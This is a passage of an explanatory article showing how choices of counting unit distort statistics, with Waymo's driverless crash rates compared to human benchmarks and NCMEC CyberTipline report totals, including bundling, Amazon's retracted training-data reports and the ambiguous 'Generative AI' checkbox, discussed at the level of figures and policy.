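An error of that size could hide most of a real safety advantage. Jang summarizes a 2024 study by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which found that over 7.1 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's rate of police-reported crashed vehicles was 55% below the human benchmark. If human crashes involved 1.8 vehicles on average, a benchmark that counted human crashes instead of crashed vehicles would have shrunk that reduction to 19%.

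The most recent comparison Jang cites, by Teoh and colleagues (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that driverless Waymo vehicles were in police-reportable crashes at a rate 68% lower than human drivers in the same areas and years. The same mistake would have reduced the difference to about 42%. The institute's figure is probably the better one to quote because it comes from outside Waymo.

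Both studies also count only those company-reported crashes that the police recorded or that would have been serious enough to report to them. Companies must tell NHTSA about many minor bumps that a human driver would never report. Using a language model, Jang classified 295 of the 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 as serious enough, or possibly serious enough, for a police report. Comparing all 828 with police-reported human crashes would therefore exaggerate the automated rate about 2.8-fold. Together with the confusion between crashes and vehicles, this error could make a fleet that is as safe as human drivers look about five times as dangerous. The 295 may be somewhat too low, because some written accounts leave out injuries or airbag deployments that the company recorded elsewhere on the form.

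The counting unit also affects the measured mix of crash types. In the example, single-car crashes are 20% of all crashes but involve only 11% of the crashed vehicles. Jang counts crashed vehicles for human drivers and finds that the single-vehicle share of driverless crashes is 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. Counting crashes instead of vehicles for human drivers would have made the automated vehicles look even better on this measure, although it makes them look worse on overall rates.

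A crashed-vehicle count also includes collisions the other driver caused. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers as a whole, the ratio is one to one, because a simple rear-end crash has one vehicle that hits and one that is hit. The estimate is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from about one in 20 to one in four), but even the upper end is far below the human ratio. The ratio doesn't fully measure fault, since a car that brakes abruptly may get hit more often.

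### How bundling lowered the CyberTipline total

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is a nonprofit that runs the CyberTipline, the US system for reporting child sexual exploitation. Federal law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) when they become aware of it, but doesn't require them to look for it.

In 2024 NCMEC began letting large platforms bundle related reports. If thousands of users share the same viral meme, the platform can file one or a few reports that include every user and incident. Meta started bundling in March 2024 and was still the only company doing so a year later, according to *Testimony of Yiota Souras* (2025), a statement to Congress by NCMEC's chief legal officer.

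| | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 36.2 million | 20.5 million | −43% |
| Incidents | 36.2 million | 29.2 million | −19% |

The table follows Souras in treating each 2023 report as one incident, since bundling didn't exist yet. Bundling accounts for about 8.7 million of the 15.7 million drop in reports. The other seven million is a real drop in incidents that platforms reported.

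Facebook accounts for nearly all of that drop, with about 6.9 million fewer reports even after NCMEC adjusted for bundling. Souras thinks the most probable cause is end-to-end encryption, which prevents a platform from reading its users' messages. The timing fits, since Facebook Messenger made encryption the default between December 2023 and the summer of 2024. Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and Synchronoss also reported at least 20% less than in 2023. NCMEC (2025) attributes the lower total to bundling and to platforms detecting or reporting less, and none of these declines is evidence that people committed fewer crimes.

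Bundling also makes it hard to compare companies. Meta filed nearly 11 million reports in 2025, more than half the total, according to The Washington Times (2026). If Meta was still bundling, many of those reports cover several incidents. Amazon instead filed a separate report for each suspected file in its AI training data.

Amazon's reports also affect the overall trend. The CyberTipline received 21.35 million reports in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. That total appears to include 1.09 million reports that Amazon later retracted as false alarms. Without them, the 4% rise becomes a fall of about 1%. Meta's bundling still distorts this comparison, because it covered all of 2025 but only ten months of 2024.

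Reports contained 63.0 million images, videos and other files in 2024, according to NCMEC's *Our Impact*, and 61.8 million in 2025. Many files are copies. In the 2025 reports, 13.9 million of the 29.4 million images and 7.3 million of the 26.3 million videos were unique. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in reports over 20 years, so neither the file count nor the report count measures the number of victims.

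NCMEC seems to use yet another unit when it describes how it handled the reports. It referred more than 18.8 million to law enforcement and classed more than 4.5 million as informational, meaning they lacked enough detail or contained viral material that people had already reported many times. Those figures total 23.3 million, two million more than the number of reports received. NCMEC may have counted a report more than once if it went to several agencies.

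### The "Generative AI" box

NCMEC began tracking reports that involve generative AI in 2023. It counted 4,700 that year, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. At face value, that is a 22-fold increase from 2024 to 2025.

The reporting form has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick it for very different reasons. A ticked box can mean that a user generated an abusive image, typed a request for one, or uploaded an existing image to an AI service. It can also mean that a company found the material in AI training data.

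Amazon ticked the box for matches to known CSAM that it found in training data from the public web. It removed the matches before training its models. In the first half of 2025 it filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports with the box ticked. The New York Times published the total that July under a headline about AI-generated images "flooding the internet", and a press release for a Senate bill later cited the article. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that, according to Amazon, none of the company's reports involved AI-generated material.

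Amazon (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley that it had filed 1,098,047 reports of suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in 2025 and that human reviewers later found 99.6% of them to be false alarms. The reviewers confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671. The company had deliberately set its matching software to flag doubtful cases.

The table shows what NCMEC counted in 2025, using the breakdown in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) and Amazon's own figure for its reports. Every number except Amazon's is a rounded minimum.

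| What the report was about | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scan of training data | 1,098,047 |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users who tried to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Users who used AI on a CSAM file without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as abusive chats | 3,000 |
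| Unclear how AI was involved | 133,000 |

Without Amazon's scan, about 330,000 reports remain, but subtracting Amazon's reports from the total of 1.5 million would leave about 400,000. NCMEC doesn't explain the difference. NCMEC says more than 182,000 reports involved offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-made CSAM. That figure is the sum of the three largest user categories in the table.

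In most of the 182,000 cases, someone used AI on an existing file without a text prompt. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* describes these users as trying to "engage or alter" the file, so some may not have produced a new image. The 182,000 is therefore a count of reported behavior, not of AI-generated images.

### How much the remaining reports grew

The 330,000 reports that remain are about five times the 67,000 from 2024, but this comparison excludes Amazon's training-data reports only from 2025. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of them had the box ticked, everyone else filed about 36,000 that year, and the increase is about ninefold. That is probably more accurate than fivefold, and both are far below 22-fold.

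Given NCMEC's later breakdown, Pfefferkorn went too far in concluding in January that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM and that reports of it were very low in volume. The 182,000 offender reports alone are 2.7 times the 2024 total, which includes Amazon's reports. Some of the growth may come from AI companies looking harder or reporting more consistently, but it would be risky to assume that all of it does.

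The form also lets companies label individual files as AI-generated. Relying on that label would have led people to underestimate the amount of AI-generated material, whereas the checkbox led them to overestimate it. From 2023 to 2025, companies labeled just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated. NCMEC's staff examined the files and identified more than 158,000, about 14 times as many.

According to NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights*, the number of files that companies labelled as AI-generated CSAM grew about 500% from the first half of 2024 to the second. The numbers were still small, with about 900 files in reports referred to the United States in the second half, and more consistent labelling may explain part of the increase. The staff's total of 158,000 is better evidence of scale, but it combines three years, so it can't show a trend.

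The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, offers evidence that doesn't depend on the CyberTipline. Its analysts review suspected material and decide whether it is AI-generated. By the foundation's count, they confirmed two AI-generated abuse videos in the first half of 2024 and 1,286 in the first half of 2025. A percentage increase from a base of two means little, and the count depends on where the analysts searched. Still, an ambiguous checkbox or false matches in training data can't explain more than a thousand confirmed videos, which are good evidence that this kind of material has become much more common.

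NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM from 2024 and 2025. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life. The true number of victims is probably much higher, since investigators can't identify every child in the images they receive.

### Reports follow detection and the law

*Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of CyberTipline statistics, distinguishes between incidents that are illegal, detected, reported and uniquely actionable. The number of reports can change a lot without any change in the number of crimes.

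Platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, a more than twelvefold rise. The REPORT Act made these reports mandatory in May 2024. NCMEC attributes the increase to the law and considers the new figure more realistic. The 2023 total was much too low, so it was not good evidence that trafficking was rare.

Rules can also lower the total. In December 2020 a change in European Union law barred platforms from voluntarily scanning for CSAM, and reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58% until a temporary exemption allowed scanning again. That exemption expired on April 3, 2026, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. If platforms stop scanning again, the 2026 total could fall sharply even if abuse stays the same or grows.
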